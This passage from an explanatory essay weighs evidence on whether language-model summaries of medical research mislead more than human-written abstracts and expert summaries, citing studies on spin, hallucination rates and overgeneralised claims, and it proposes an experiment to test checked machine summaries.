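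Correct figures also limit the damage a misleading comment can do, though they don't prevent it. The breast cancer abstract gave the correct hazard ratio and interval alongside its flattering conclusion. Across abstracts of this kind, spin raised the clinicians' ratings by less than a point out of ten.

The defenders' other argument is that people write misleading summaries too. Since 58% of conclusions about disappointing trials contain spin, an imperfect machine could still be an improvement. Several studies have compared human and machine summaries directly, with mixed results.

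Stenzl and colleagues report the most favourable figures for machines, but the figures are weak evidence about whether machine-written or human-written summaries are more misleading. A panel of five language models classed 9.6% of the facts in machine-written summaries as hallucinations, against 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by people. The machine-written summaries were scientific ones, and they covered different articles. The panel also treated anything missing from the title and abstract as a hallucination, so a correct explanation that a human writer had added for lay readers would count against the summary.

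*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which machine-written summaries of radiology reports and patients' records were as good as experts' summaries in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports similar ratings for machine-written and expert summaries of a document on knee rehabilitation, but warns that its small study is not evidence that the two are equivalent. Neither study was about trial results, where writers have more reason to exaggerate.

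People did better than models in the fairest comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* and had three models summarise the same articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. Those models are now outdated, and the test left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. The experts were also writing for other experts and had less reason to exaggerate than a trial's investigators or a company's press office.

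None of these comparisons includes a summariser with the partial checks that its defenders propose, but the 2014 experiment could be adapted to test one. Researchers would take trials with a disappointing primary outcome, give doctors either the published abstract or a checked machine-written summary, and ask how beneficial the treatment seems. The doctors' answers would show whether the checked summaries mislead less than the published abstracts.
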